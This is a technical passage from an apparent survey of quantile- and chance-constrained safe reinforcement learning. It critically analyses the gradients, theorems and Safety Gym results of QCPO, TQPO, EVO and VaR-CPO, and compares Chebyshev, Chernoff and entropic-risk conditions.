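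The policy gradient theorem requires a cost function that does not depend on the policy, but the extra cost depends on it through the weights. Jung and colleagues therefore compute $\tilde c$ from a fixed base policy, in practice the policy before the current update, and argue that the error is small as long as the new policy stays close to the base policy.

The example shows that this argument fails. With the extra cost frozen, A and B both appear to cost 9.6, so the estimated gradient is zero, although the true slope is −3.84. The extra cost changes as fast as the quantile does, and freezing it removes the effect the gradient was meant to capture.

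The proof does not account for this because it assumes that the change in $\tilde c$ is at most a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. Jung and colleagues describe this as basically a continuity condition, but for small changes in policy the divergence shrinks with the square of the change. When $p$ moves from 0.50 to 0.51, the extra cost of A changes by 0.038 and the divergence is 0.0002, a ratio of about 190. When $p$ moves only to 0.501, the ratio is about 1,900. No constant is large enough, and in general the assumption can hold only if the extra cost does not depend on the policy.

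Fortunately, the program uses a different formula. In place of $c + \tilde c + \gamma q(s') - q(s)$, it uses

$$A_q = w\,\big(c + \gamma q(s') - q(s)\big)$$

as the cost advantage. Jung and colleagues justify the switch by noting that both expressions have the same average under the old policy. That does not make their gradients equal, and here the difference helps. In the example $A_q$ is −1.92 for A and 1.92 for B, so the slope is −3.84, exactly right. For a single decision, the new formula is the correct gradient up to the curvature of the distribution functions. In longer episodes, the correct gradient would also multiply each step's term by the weights of all earlier steps, which the algorithm leaves out.

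### The quantile network and the Weibull tail

The algorithm needs quantiles and densities to compute $A_q$. A network estimates 25 quantiles of future cost in each state, at levels 0.02, 0.06 and so on up to 0.98. Its loss combines quantile regression with the squared error between the average of the 25 outputs and the observed cost.

For the densities, QCPO fits a Weibull distribution to the top eight quantiles, from level 0.70 upwards:

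$$\Pr(C > x) = \exp\big(-(x/\beta)^\alpha\big).$$

Two more small networks output $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each state, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. With $\alpha = 2$ the tail falls off about as fast as a normal distribution's, and a smaller $\alpha$ gives a heavier tail. For example, if the 0.90-quantile is 15 and the 0.98-quantile is 30, the fit has $\alpha \approx 0.76$ and gives a 0.13% probability of a cost above 60. A normal distribution with the same two quantiles gives 0.016%, about an eighth of that.

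The idea comes from large deviations theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of extreme outcomes decay. The theory shows that a decay rate exists for averages over long runs of certain Markov chains, but not that the rate has the Weibull form. Jung and colleagues chose that form because the true rate is hard to derive.

The Weibull fit affects the algorithm only through the weights $w$. These varied so much on real samples that Jung and colleagues replaced $w$ by $1 + \log w$, with the logarithm cut off at ±0.5, which keeps every weight between 0.5 and 1.5. In the coin-toss example, this changes the slope only from −3.84 to −3.76. The printed formula also takes both densities in $w$ from the next state's fit, although the theory requires the density in the denominator to come from the current state's fit. In the example, the printed formula would make both weights 1 and the slope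 −4.0, the same as without weights.

### The training loop

QCPO builds on PPO and repeats the following steps for 5 million time steps:

1. It runs the current policy for 12,000 steps, or 12 full episodes.
2. It updates the reward critic, the quantile network and the Weibull parameters.
3. It computes $A_r - \lambda A_q$ for each step and makes eight PPO passes over the batch, with no incentive to move an action's probability beyond 0.9 to 1.1 times its old value.
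4. It updates the multiplier by $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + 0.1\,(\hat q - d)\big)$, where $\hat q$ is the quantile of the costs of 100 observed episodes.

The fourth step does not use the quantile network or the Weibull fit, so the multiplier can correct for errors in them, as in Safe Langevin SAC. But 100 episodes take more than eight batches to collect, so $\hat q$ lags behind the policy.

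The policy also includes a recurrent network that receives the previous action, reward and cost at every step, so it can track how much of the budget remains. A chance-constrained policy should take the remaining budget into account, but the update does little to encourage this. $A_q$ depends on the quantile of *future* cost, so an action that would add 5 to that quantile gets the same penalty whether the agent has incurred no cost so far or has already exceeded the budget.

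### Testing the assumptions

The theorems assume that the distribution function of the future cost from every state is smooth and strictly increasing over all non-negative costs. The costs in the experiments do not satisfy this. Each step costs 0 or 1, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 100, and the distribution function is flat above 100. An episode in which the robot touches nothing costs exactly 0, so the function also jumps at zero.

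Jumps matter because a quantile can stay the same while safety improves. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 50 in 15% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Its 0.9-quantile is 50. If the share of costly episodes falls to 11%, the quantile is still 50, and at 10% it drops to 0. While the share is above 10%, the quantile's gradient is zero, so it gives no direction for improvement. When costs take many different values, the jumps are small and treating the distribution as smooth may be a fair approximation, but nobody has bounded the error for such costs.

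Even without jumps, the smoothness condition demands a lot. Let $R$ bound how far the quantile can shift in a single step. Within a distance $R$ of the quantile, the distribution function must be nearly straight, with an average slope that differs from the density at the quantile by no more than a factor set by a small number $\kappa$. The error in writing the quantile as an expected sum is then at most

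$$\frac{\kappa R}{(1-\kappa)(1-\gamma)} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, this is about 11. A budget of 15 over 1,000 steps corresponds to a discounted budget of 1.5, so the bound allows an error about seven times the discounted budget.

The third requirement is deterministic dynamics, in which the state and action fix the next state. Weighting some outcomes more than others amounts to changing the policy, provided that only the agent's own choices are random. If the environment is random too, the weights also change its transition probabilities, and the quantile becomes an expected cost under dynamics that differ from the real ones. Two of the three main test tasks don't meet this requirement because a new goal appears at a random place whenever the robot reaches the old one.

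### What the improvement theorem guarantees

Jung and colleagues' last theorem concerns one policy update at a fixed multiplier. It bounds the improvement in the quantity that training is meant to maximise, $J_r - \lambda(q - d)$, from below by the improvement in the algorithm's own estimate, minus two terms. One grows with the distance between the old and the new policy. The other comes from the curvature error and equals

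$$\lambda\,\frac{(2-\gamma)R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa} .$$

For $\lambda = 1$ and the same numbers as before, this is about 1,100. Trained policies earn returns between −2 and 20 on these tasks, so no update could improve the estimate enough for the theorem to apply. The first term also contains a constant, taken from the Kullback–Leibler assumption, that generally does not exist.

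Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would guarantee progress only on a weighted difference of reward and quantile, which an update can increase by gaining reward while the quantile rises. The theorem does not show that the quantile falls below $d$ or stays there, or that training converges. The evidence that QCPO keeps violations at the permitted rate is therefore entirely experimental.

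### Three tasks, ten seeds

Jung and colleagues tested QCPO on modified Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 15 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In SimpleButtonEnv, the robot touches two buttons in turn and must avoid three hazards, all in fixed places. DynamicEnv, which comes from the WCSAC experiments, has random layouts and goals. GremlinEnv adds moving obstacles. They trained each method with ten random seeds. The violation rate is the share of the latest 100 training episodes that went over budget.

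PPO with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier held the average cost near 15, as intended, but about 35% of its episodes went over the budget on the first two tasks and 30% on GremlinEnv. QCPO's violation rates settled near their targets of 10% and 20% on all three tasks. WCSAC, which limits an estimated CVaR and so should have been stricter than necessary, met the targets only on SimpleButtonEnv. On that task, where both methods were safe enough, QCPO earned more reward.

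QCPO also reached stricter targets of 5% and 2% on the two tasks tested, but it took longer. A 2% target allows two violations in 100 episodes, so the multiplier depends on only a few observations.

Jung and colleagues attribute WCSAC's failures to its use of a normal distribution. In their most direct test, they replaced the normal distribution with a Weibull fit, and WCSAC then met both targets on DynamicEnv. This supports their explanation, although in the later WCSAC experiments a new critic seems to have lowered costs for reasons other than the shape of the tail.

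The comparison between QCPO and WCSAC doesn't isolate the effect of how each handles the tail, because they also set their multipliers differently: WCSAC uses its critic, while QCPO uses the costs of observed episodes. Jung and colleagues did not include a useful control, PPO with an ordinary expected-cost advantage and a multiplier that follows the observed quantile. Such an agent would keep raising the multiplier until few enough episodes went over budget, and it might well have reached the same violation rates without any quantile gradient.

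### TQPO: a gradient from samples

Li, Ruan and Geng (2025) argue in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that QCPO's approximations make it too cautious. Their method, Tilted Quantile Policy Optimization (TQPO), estimates the quantile's gradient directly from sampled episodes, without a tail distribution or extra cost. Jiang, Peng and Hu (2022) had used a related approach in *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, for agents that maximise a quantile of their reward with no constraint.

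The gradient follows from the definition of a quantile. Let $F(x;\theta) = \Pr(C \le x)$ be the distribution function of the cost under a policy with parameters $\theta$, and let $f$ be its density. For a continuous distribution, $F(q;\theta) = 1 - \varepsilon$ whatever the policy. When $\theta$ changes, $q$ must therefore move so as to keep $F$ constant:

$$f(q)\,\nabla_\theta q + \nabla_\theta F(q;\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_\theta q = -\frac{\nabla_\theta F(q;\theta)}{f(q)} .$$

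The usual policy-gradient argument gives $\nabla_\theta F(q;\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{C \le q\}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$. As with the safety probability, adding a constant changes nothing on average, so we can replace $-\mathbf{1}\{C \le q\}$ by $\mathbf{1}\{C > q\}$:

$$\nabla_\theta q = \frac{1}{f(q)}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{C > q\}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

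To lower the quantile, training has to make episodes with costs above it less likely. In the coin-toss example, raising $p$ changes $F(9.6)$ at a rate of $0.96 - 0.64 = 0.32$. Dividing by the density of 1/12 and reversing the sign gives −3.84 again.

Li and colleagues drop the density $f(q)$ because it is hard to estimate. The density is always positive, so dropping it changes the length of the quantile gradient but not its direction. This also shifts the balance between reward and cost, but the multiplier can adjust for that during training. The remaining term is the gradient of the probability that the cost exceeds the current quantile. When the quantile equals $d$, this is the chance-constraint gradient of Chow and colleagues, which applies a fixed penalty to each violation.

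Before that point, TQPO has an advantage over the fixed charge. Chow and colleagues' gradient vanishes when no episode in a batch exceeds $d$, and treats all episodes alike when they all do. TQPO compares episodes with a threshold that moves with the policy, so about a share $\varepsilon$ of them always lies above it. After each batch, TQPO moves the threshold part of the way towards that batch's quantile.

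### A reversed sign

The equations that Li and colleagues print do not match this derivation. Their calculation of $\nabla_\theta F$ begins with the probability that the cost is at least $q$, where the distribution function is the probability that it is at most $q$. The wrong sign then carries through to the policy update, whose advantage is

$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{C \le q\} .$$

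As written, this penalises episodes whose cost is *below* the quantile and steers the agent towards high-cost ones. The correct term is $-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{C > q\}$ or, equivalently on average, $+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{C \le q\}$. The 2024 preprint and the 2025 published version both contain this error. The summary of the algorithm also mistakenly adds the gradient of a loss that training should minimise. An agent trained with both formulas exactly as written would avoid both cost and reward.

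The code used in the experiments almost certainly did not use these signs. With them, the multiplier would have kept rising while the quantile was above the budget, pushing the policy towards episodes with ever higher costs, but the trained agents stayed within budget about as often as intended. Anyone implementing TQPO from the paper should still derive the sign themselves.

To enforce the chance constraint, an implementation should also take the quantile over the total costs of episodes. Li and colleagues instead define $F$ over the future costs from all the states in a batch, and a state late in an episode has little cost ahead of it. If a robot spent the first 40 of 1,000 steps in a hazard in every episode, at a cost of 1 per step, only 4% of states would have any cost ahead. The 0.95-quantile over states would then be 0, although every episode has a total cost of 40.

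### The tilted multiplier

The "tilt" in TQPO's name concerns the multiplier $\lambda$. At the start of training, the quantile may be several times the budget $d$. With $d = 15$ and a quantile of 60, the ordinary rule raises $\lambda$ by 45 times the step size in one round. When the agent later becomes too cautious, $\lambda$ can fall by at most 15 times the step size per round, since the quantile cannot go below zero. So $\lambda$ falls much more slowly than it rose, and the agent remains overcautious for a long time.

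Li and colleagues therefore use different step sizes for the two directions:

$$\eta_{\text{up}} = \frac{F_q(d) + \delta}{1 + \delta}, \qquad \eta_{\text{down}} = \frac{1 - F_q(d) + \delta}{1 + \delta},$$

where $F_q(d)$ is the share of sampled quantiles that are within the budget and $\delta$ is a small constant. While all of them are above the budget and $\delta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ rises with a step size of 0.09, and its first fall has a step size close to 1. In the example above, the increase per round shrinks from 45 to about 4, and the largest decrease stays near 15.

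This remedy weakens the constraint. Suppose the quantile is 2 above the budget in nine rounds out of ten and 2 below it in the tenth. With a step size of 1, the ordinary rule raises $\lambda$ by 1.6 per round on average, which pushes the policy back towards the limit. Under the tilted rule with $\delta = 0$, the nine small increases and the one large decrease cancel, so $\lambda$ stays where it is although the policy breaks the limit in 90% of rounds. In this example $\lambda$ rises only if the smoothing constant $\delta$ is positive, and with $\delta = 0.1$ it rises by 0.15 per round on average, less than a tenth of the ordinary correction.

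### Convergence on paper

According to Li and colleagues' main theorem, TQPO converges to the optimal solution of the quantile-constrained problem. Chow and colleagues claimed only that their method converges to a local optimum. Both proofs rely on updates at different speeds and require that some policy stays strictly within the limit.

The stronger conclusion relies on a stronger assumption, that the Lagrangian is strictly concave in the policy's parameters. This assumption fails for the neural networks that TQPO trains. A strictly concave function has at most one maximum, but swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, changes the parameters without changing the policy, so when one setting of the parameters is optimal, others nearly always are too.

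The proof also covers a different algorithm from the one in the experiments. It assumes that the policy follows the exact gradient of the Lagrangian, but the program uses PPO's clipped loss and omits the density. It also requires the multiplier's step sizes to shrink towards zero, and the tilted step sizes do not shrink by themselves.

### Higher returns at nearly the same safety

Li and colleagues compared TQPO with QCPO on the same three tasks (SimpleButtonEnv is called SimpleEnv here), with a budget of 15 and five seeds. "Safe" is the share of episodes within budget.

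| Task | Target | QCPO: return | Safe | TQPO: return | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEnv | 90% | 8.6 | 92% | 16.1 | 89% |
| SimpleEnv | 95% | 2.1 | 97% | 14.2 | 95% |
| DynamicEnv | 90% | 10.0 | 91% | 14.4 | 90% |
| DynamicEnv | 95% | 3.5 | 97% | 12.5 | 94% |
| GremlinEnv | 90% | 0.33 | 92% | 0.77 | 90% |
| GremlinEnv | 95% | −1.43 | 94% | −0.66 | 93% |

TQPO earned more than QCPO in every row, and almost seven times as much on SimpleEnv with the stricter target. PPO with a limit on average cost kept fewer than 70% of its episodes within budget.

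With a target of 95%, the table shows that TQPO reached 94% on DynamicEnv and 93% on GremlinEnv, although Li and colleagues conclude that it satisfies all the quantile constraints. Its violation rates of 6% and 7% are a fifth and two fifths above the permitted 5%. Results varied by about one percentage point between seeds, so the shortfall on DynamicEnv may be chance, but the one on GremlinEnv is less likely to be. QCPO also missed the target on GremlinEnv, with 94%. At that level of safety neither method learned the task. Both had negative returns, which means that the robot reached hardly any goals.

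The ablations show where the gain came from. Both columns have a target of 95%.

| Variant | SimpleEnv: return | Safe | DynamicEnv: return | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCPO | 2.1 | 97% | 3.5 | 97% |
| TQPO without tilt | 10.3 | 96% | 5.26 | 95% |
| TQPO with fixed tilt | 13.9 | 92% | 11.9 | 92% |
| TQPO | 14.2 | 95% | 12.5 | 94% |

The sampled gradient accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over QCPO on SimpleEnv, while the tilt accounts for four fifths of it on DynamicEnv. The variant with a fixed tilt always uses a step size of 0.2 to raise the multiplier and 0.8 to lower it. Its safety rate was 92% on both tasks, as expected when the penalty for overruns falls faster than it rises. Adding the tilted multiplier to QCPO also increased its return, but lowered its safety rate from 97% to 95%.

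On DynamicEnv, adding the tilt more than doubled TQPO's return and lowered its safety by one percentage point. The extra violations alone are unlikely to explain so large a gain. The version without the tilt had probably become too cautious early in training and was still recovering when training ended. Li and colleagues describe the benefit as a higher return within the same number of training rounds, and Jung and colleagues had found that QCPO needs longer for strict targets. With more training, part of the difference might disappear.

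QCPO and TQPO approximate the gradient in very different ways, but both adjust a multiplier using observed quantiles, and both end within about two percentage points of their targets. This suggests that the multiplier mainly determines how often the agent exceeds its budget, and that the quality of the gradient approximation mainly determines how much reward the agent earns at that rate.

### EVO: a margin above the mean

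Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that QCPO and WCSAC make too little use of the rare episodes with extreme costs. Their method, EVO, fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which costs exceed a threshold. This family is more flexible than the Weibull because it includes both tails that fall off very slowly and tails that end at a maximum, as bounded costs require. EVO also replays steps with extreme rewards or costs more often during training.

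EVO uses the mean cost as the threshold for its Pareto fit. Each update must keep the predicted mean, plus a margin from the fitted tail, within the budget. If the budget is 15 and the margin is 8, the mean may be at most 7. The margin is constant within an update, so the constraint acts only on the policy's average cost, and the tail determines how low that average must be. EVO is therefore closer to a self-adjusting limit on the mean than to a quantile gradient. The theorem behind the Pareto fit applies to high thresholds, and the mean is not a high threshold, but the fit still matched the tail of sampled costs better than a normal distribution did.

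To obtain more extreme samples, Gao and colleagues reuse costs from older policies and multiply each cost by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's. This preserves the mean but distorts the tail, because the ratio should be used to weight the sample. If the new policy is half as likely to take an action that led to a cost of 40, EVO records a cost of 20, when it should treat a cost of 40 as half as frequent. Gao and colleagues nonetheless report that EVO had fewer violations during training than the methods they compared it with, at competitive returns.

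## Bounds from the mean, the variance and exponential costs

QCPO and EVO fit a curve to the tail of the cost distribution, and the first version of WCSAC assumes a normal distribution. If the true distribution has another shape, the agent may exceed its budget more often than the fit predicts. Markov's inequality holds for any distribution of nonnegative costs, but it allows only a very low average cost. A designer who also knows the variance, or the average of an exponential of the cost, can usually allow a much higher average cost.

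### The one-sided Chebyshev condition

Let $m$ be the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the episode cost $C$, and suppose that $m$ is below the budget $d$. For any $u \ge 0$, an episode that costs at least $d$ has $(C - m + u)^2 \ge (d - m + u)^2$. Markov's inequality, applied to the square on the left, gives

$$\Pr(C \ge d) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[(C-m+u)^2]}{(d-m+u)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 + u^2}{(d-m+u)^2} .$$

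The right-hand side is smallest at $u = \sigma^2/(d-m)$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + (d-m)^2)$. This is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also known as Cantelli's inequality. The bound is at most $\varepsilon$, and the chance constraint therefore holds, if

$$m + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}} \;\le\; d .$$

The factor in front of $\sigma$ is 3 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 4.36 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 31.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. With a budget of $d = 100$ and $\sigma = 10$, the mean may be at most 56.4 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. No condition that uses only the mean and the standard deviation can safely allow a higher mean, because an episode cost of 100 with probability 0.05 and 54.1 otherwise has this mean and standard deviation and reaches the budget in exactly 5% of cases.

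Episodes with unusually low costs also increase the variance, so an agent can sometimes satisfy the condition by raising the cost of those episodes. Suppose an episode costs 50 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The mean is 45 and the standard deviation is 15, so the left-hand side is 110 and the policy fails the condition with a budget of 100, although it never costs more than 50. If every episode cost 50, the standard deviation would be zero and the policy would pass.

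### The Chernoff condition

Squaring is only one way to give high costs more weight. For any $\beta > 0$, Markov's inequality applied to $e^{\beta C}$ gives the Chernoff bound, $\Pr(C \ge d) \le e^{-\beta d}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]$. Setting the right-hand side to at most $\varepsilon$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big] + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;\le\; d .$$

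The chance constraint holds if at least one $\beta$ satisfies this condition. For a normal distribution, the first term is $m + \beta\sigma^2/2$, the best choice is $\beta = \sqrt{2\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\sigma$, and the condition becomes $m + \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\varepsilon)} \le d$. The factor multiplying $\sigma$ is 2.45 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 3.7 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$, so a small $\varepsilon$ requires a much smaller margin between $m$ and $d$ than under Chebyshev.

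The Chernoff bound doesn't require a normal distribution, but using it without that assumption requires estimating $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]$, which can depend on episodes that almost never occur. In the example with $d = 100$ and $\sigma = 10$, the best $\beta$ is 0.245, and an episode that costs 150 then counts about 200,000 times as much as one that costs 100. If one episode in a million cost 150, hardly any sample would contain one, yet the bound would rise from 5% to about 26%, or to 7% with a better $\beta$.

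### Entropic risk

The term $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]$ is the *entropic risk* of the cost. It comes from older work on risk-sensitive decisions, which mostly concerns rewards. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives it from the exponential utility function $u(x) = (1 - e^{-\beta x})/\beta$, which describes how much a person values an amount of money $x$. A person with this utility function values an uncertain reward $X$ as much as a sure amount of $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta X}]$. For example, a fair coin toss that pays either 0 or 100 is worth 38 to a risk-averse person with $\beta = 0.01$ and 62 to a risk-seeking person with $\beta = -0.01$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the value approaches the mean of 50.

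Exponentials suit sequential problems because $e^{\beta(c + C')} = e^{\beta c}\,e^{\beta C'}$, where $c$ is the cost of the current step and $C'$ is the total cost of later steps. Without discounting, the average $W(s) = \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]$ from state $s$ therefore obeys a recursion like Bellman's, with a product in place of the sum: $W(s) = \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta c}\,W(s')]$. An agent that only minimises this average can ignore the cost so far, but an agent that also earns a separate reward has to track it, because the same further cost raises the exponential more when the cost so far is high.

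Discounting complicates the recursion because the exponent would have to shrink by a factor of $\gamma$ at every step. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) is one of several works that instead apply the entropic risk measure again at each step with the same $\beta$. For costs, the resulting value is never lower than the entropic risk of the discounted total, so a limit on it would also guarantee the chance constraint, but more conservatively.

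Unlike CVaR, entropic risk is not coherent, because doubling an uncertain cost more than doubles its risk. A designer who switches from counting seconds in a hazard to counting milliseconds must therefore divide $\beta$ by 1,000.

### Caution in the objective

Most risk-sensitive methods build risk aversion into the objective and set no limit on cost. The agent maximises the entropic value of its reward, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which is nearly equivalent when $\beta$ is small. Wachi and colleagues note that a 2015 survey already listed the risk-sensitive criterion, citing a 2002 paper by Borkar, separately from constraints. The approach is still used, for example in *Beyond Expectation* (2026), which trains agents with exponential utility.

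Such an objective does not guarantee any particular violation rate. Suppose a robot can take a safe route with a reward of 6, or a risky one that pays 8 but fails with probability 0.2 and then pays nothing. With $\beta = 0.1$, the risky route is worth 5.8, so the robot takes the safe route and never fails. If the reward for the risky route rises to 10, that route is worth 7.0 with the same $\beta$, and the robot fails in 20% of episodes. Under a chance constraint with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it could take the risky route in at most a quarter of episodes, whatever the reward.

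Variance penalties also raise a computational problem, because the variance of the total reward does not obey the ordinary Bellman equation. *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (2019) avoids this by penalising the variation of single-step rewards, which has a linear Bellman equation, so a trust-region method like CPO's can handle it.

Constraining a risk measure does not by itself keep costs low with high probability. Wachi and colleagues describe a formulation from 2012 that limits the variance of the return, which is useful in finance, where investors weigh profit against its standard deviation. If the limit were applied to costs, a robot could satisfy it while spending 1,000 steps in hazards in every episode, since that cost never varies. *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (2020) limits entropic risk, but the risk comes from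 not knowing which model of the environment is right. The constraint penalises disagreement between models, so it adds no penalty if every plausible model predicts that one episode in ten goes badly.

The Chernoff bound turns a limit on entropic risk into a chance constraint, provided that the designer first subtracts $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\beta$ from the budget. In the example with $\beta = 0.245$, an entropic risk of at most 87.8 guarantees that at most 5% of episodes cost more than 100. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) applies this to planning by choosing the policy and $\beta$ together to optimise a Chernoff bound. The paper shows that trying a grid of values for $\beta$ loses little. With returns between −100 and 100 and a grid spacing of 0.002, the exponential average at any $\beta$ is at least 90% of the smaller of its values at the two neighbouring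 grid points.

### Five conditions compared

The table gives the highest mean cost that each condition allows when $d = 100$, $\sigma = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

| Condition | Requirement | Largest mean | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian quantile | $m + 1.645\,\sigma \le d$ | 83.6 | Normal distribution |
| Gaussian CVaR | $m + 2.063\,\sigma \le d$ | 79.4 | Normal distribution |
| Gaussian Chernoff | $m + 2.448\,\sigma \le d$ | 75.5 | Exponential averages no larger than a normal distribution's |
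| One-sided Chebyshev | $m + 4.359\,\sigma \le d$ | 56.4 | Finite variance |
| Markov | $m \le 0.05\,d$ | 5 | Cost never negative |

If costs are normally distributed, the first condition is exact and the others sacrifice reward unnecessarily. For other distributions, the first three can all allow policies that exceed the budget too often. Suppose an episode costs 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and the budget is 90. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so the left-hand sides of the three Gaussian conditions are 59, 72 and 83. The policy satisfies all three, although it exceeds its budget twice as often as permitted. It fails the Chebyshev condition, whose left-hand side is 141.

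Chebyshev's condition can be stricter than Markov's when the cost is nearly always zero and occasionally enormous. Suppose an episode costs 1,000 with probability 0.004 and nothing otherwise. The mean is 4, which satisfies Markov's condition for a budget of 100, but the standard deviation is 63, so Chebyshev's condition would require a budget of about 279. Using the variance helps when most episodes cost roughly the same.

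Like Markov's condition, the Chebyshev and Chernoff conditions with the true moments imply that $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) \le d$. For Chebyshev, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average cost of the worst share $\varepsilon$ of episodes exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$. For Chernoff, $e^{\beta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)}$ is at most the average of $e^{\beta C}$ over the worst episodes, which is at most $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]/\varepsilon$. These conditions are therefore at least as strict as an exact CVaR limit, so the reason to prefer them must be that they are easier to estimate or optimise.

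### VaR-CPO

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, make this case for the Chebyshev condition. Their method, VaR-CPO, replaces the expected-cost constraint in CPO by

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\Big)\sigma^2 - (d - m)^2 \;\le\; 0 .$$

An algorithm that works with advantages needs quantities that add up over steps. The mean does, but the variance depends on $\mathbb{E}[C^2]$, and the square of a sum contains products of costs from different steps. VaR-CPO therefore adds the discounted cost so far, $y_t$, to the state, together with the current discount $\gamma^t$. Then

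$$C^2 = \sum_t \gamma^t\big(\gamma^t c_t^2 + 2\,y_t\,c_t\big).$$

For example, if two steps cost 3 and 4 without discounting, the first contributes 9 and the second contributes $16 + 2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 = 40$, which add up to $49 = 7^2$. The running cost also determines the remaining budget, which the policy needs as an input under a chance constraint.

Substituting this into the condition and collecting terms gives an expected-cost constraint with an artificial cost and a moving limit:

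$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \tilde c_t\Big] \le \frac{m^2}{\varepsilon} + d^2, \qquad \tilde c_t = \Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\Big)\gamma^t c_t^2 + 2\Big(\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\Big)y_t + d\Big)c_t .$$

The limit moves because it contains the squared mean, which no cost per step can represent. VaR-CPO predicts how the mean will change and squares the prediction. One round of training has four steps:

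1. The agent runs its policy and estimates the mean cost and the expected total of $\tilde c_t$.
2. If the mean is below $d$, the algorithm works out how the Chebyshev condition changes with the policy's parameters. If the mean is $d$ or higher, it enters a recovery mode and uses CPO's ordinary limit on the mean instead.
3. It looks for the update that gains the most reward within that limit and within a trust region around the old policy.
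4. It updates three critics, one each for reward, cost and the artificial cost.

The recovery mode is necessary because the term $(d-m)^2$ also grows when the mean rises above the budget. With $d = 100$, $\sigma = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a policy with a mean of 200 satisfies the inequality ($1{,}900 \le 10{,}000$), although nearly every episode is far over budget. Canary, a later version of the method, applies the limit on the mean at every update, alongside the Chebyshev condition. If no step within the trust region satisfies both, Canary ignores reward and reduces the Chebyshev excess. If it cannot do that either, it reduces the mean.

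The objection about low-cost episodes also applies to the training signal. With $d = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, no discounting and a mean of 50, a small increase in an episode's cost $C$ changes the left-hand side of the condition in proportion to $38C - 1{,}800$. This is negative when $C$ is below about 47, so the constraint pushes the agent to raise the cost of those episodes. That may be harmless if the cost is battery energy, since the agent can use the extra energy to earn reward, but it is a strange incentive if the cost is time spent near people.

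### What the violation bound is worth

Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's guarantee to their constraint. If $m_{\text{old}}$ is the mean cost before the update, the new policy satisfies

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\Big)\sigma^2 - (d - m)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\tilde A + \frac{2A}{\varepsilon}\Big(m_{\text{old}} + \frac{A}{1-\gamma}\Big)\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the trust region, and $A$ and $\tilde A$ are the largest expected advantages in any state, in absolute value, for the ordinary and the artificial cost.

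With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the leading factor is about 1,400, as it is for CPO, but here it multiplies larger numbers. If $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the old mean is 50 and $A$ is only 0.1, the right-hand side is 336,000 even without $\tilde A$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted episode cost lies between 0 and 100 and its variance is at most 2,500, so the left-hand side can never exceed 47,500 and the theorem excludes nothing. The experiments with Canary used a cost discount of 1, which makes the leading factor infinite.

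The theorem's bound grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, which agrees in direction with an experiment by Tangri and Calliess. When they varied $\varepsilon$ over 500 training runs on a small grid task, stricter limits slowed learning and made it less likely that every policy during training met its limit. They attribute the slower learning to the factor $1/\varepsilon$ in the constraint's gradient, which leads the algorithm to reject more of its proposed updates.

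### Ice, snow and a battery

In their 2026 experiments with VaR-CPO, Tangri and Calliess used two environments that they built by modifying existing benchmarks, and ran each method with five seeds. The first environment, IcyLake, is a four-by-four grid of tiles that the agent must cross. A snow tile always costs 2. An ice tile usually costs 0.5, but with probability 0.1 the agent slips and the tile costs 10.5, so the average is 1.5. The constraint allows the total cost to reach 15 in at most 5% of episodes.

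All the methods learned to reach the goal. PPO, which has no constraint, and CPO, which limited the expected cost, crossed the ice because that route has a lower average cost. CPPO, which adds a CVaR constraint to PPO, met the limit on average but still had violations. Only VaR-CPO switched entirely to the snow.

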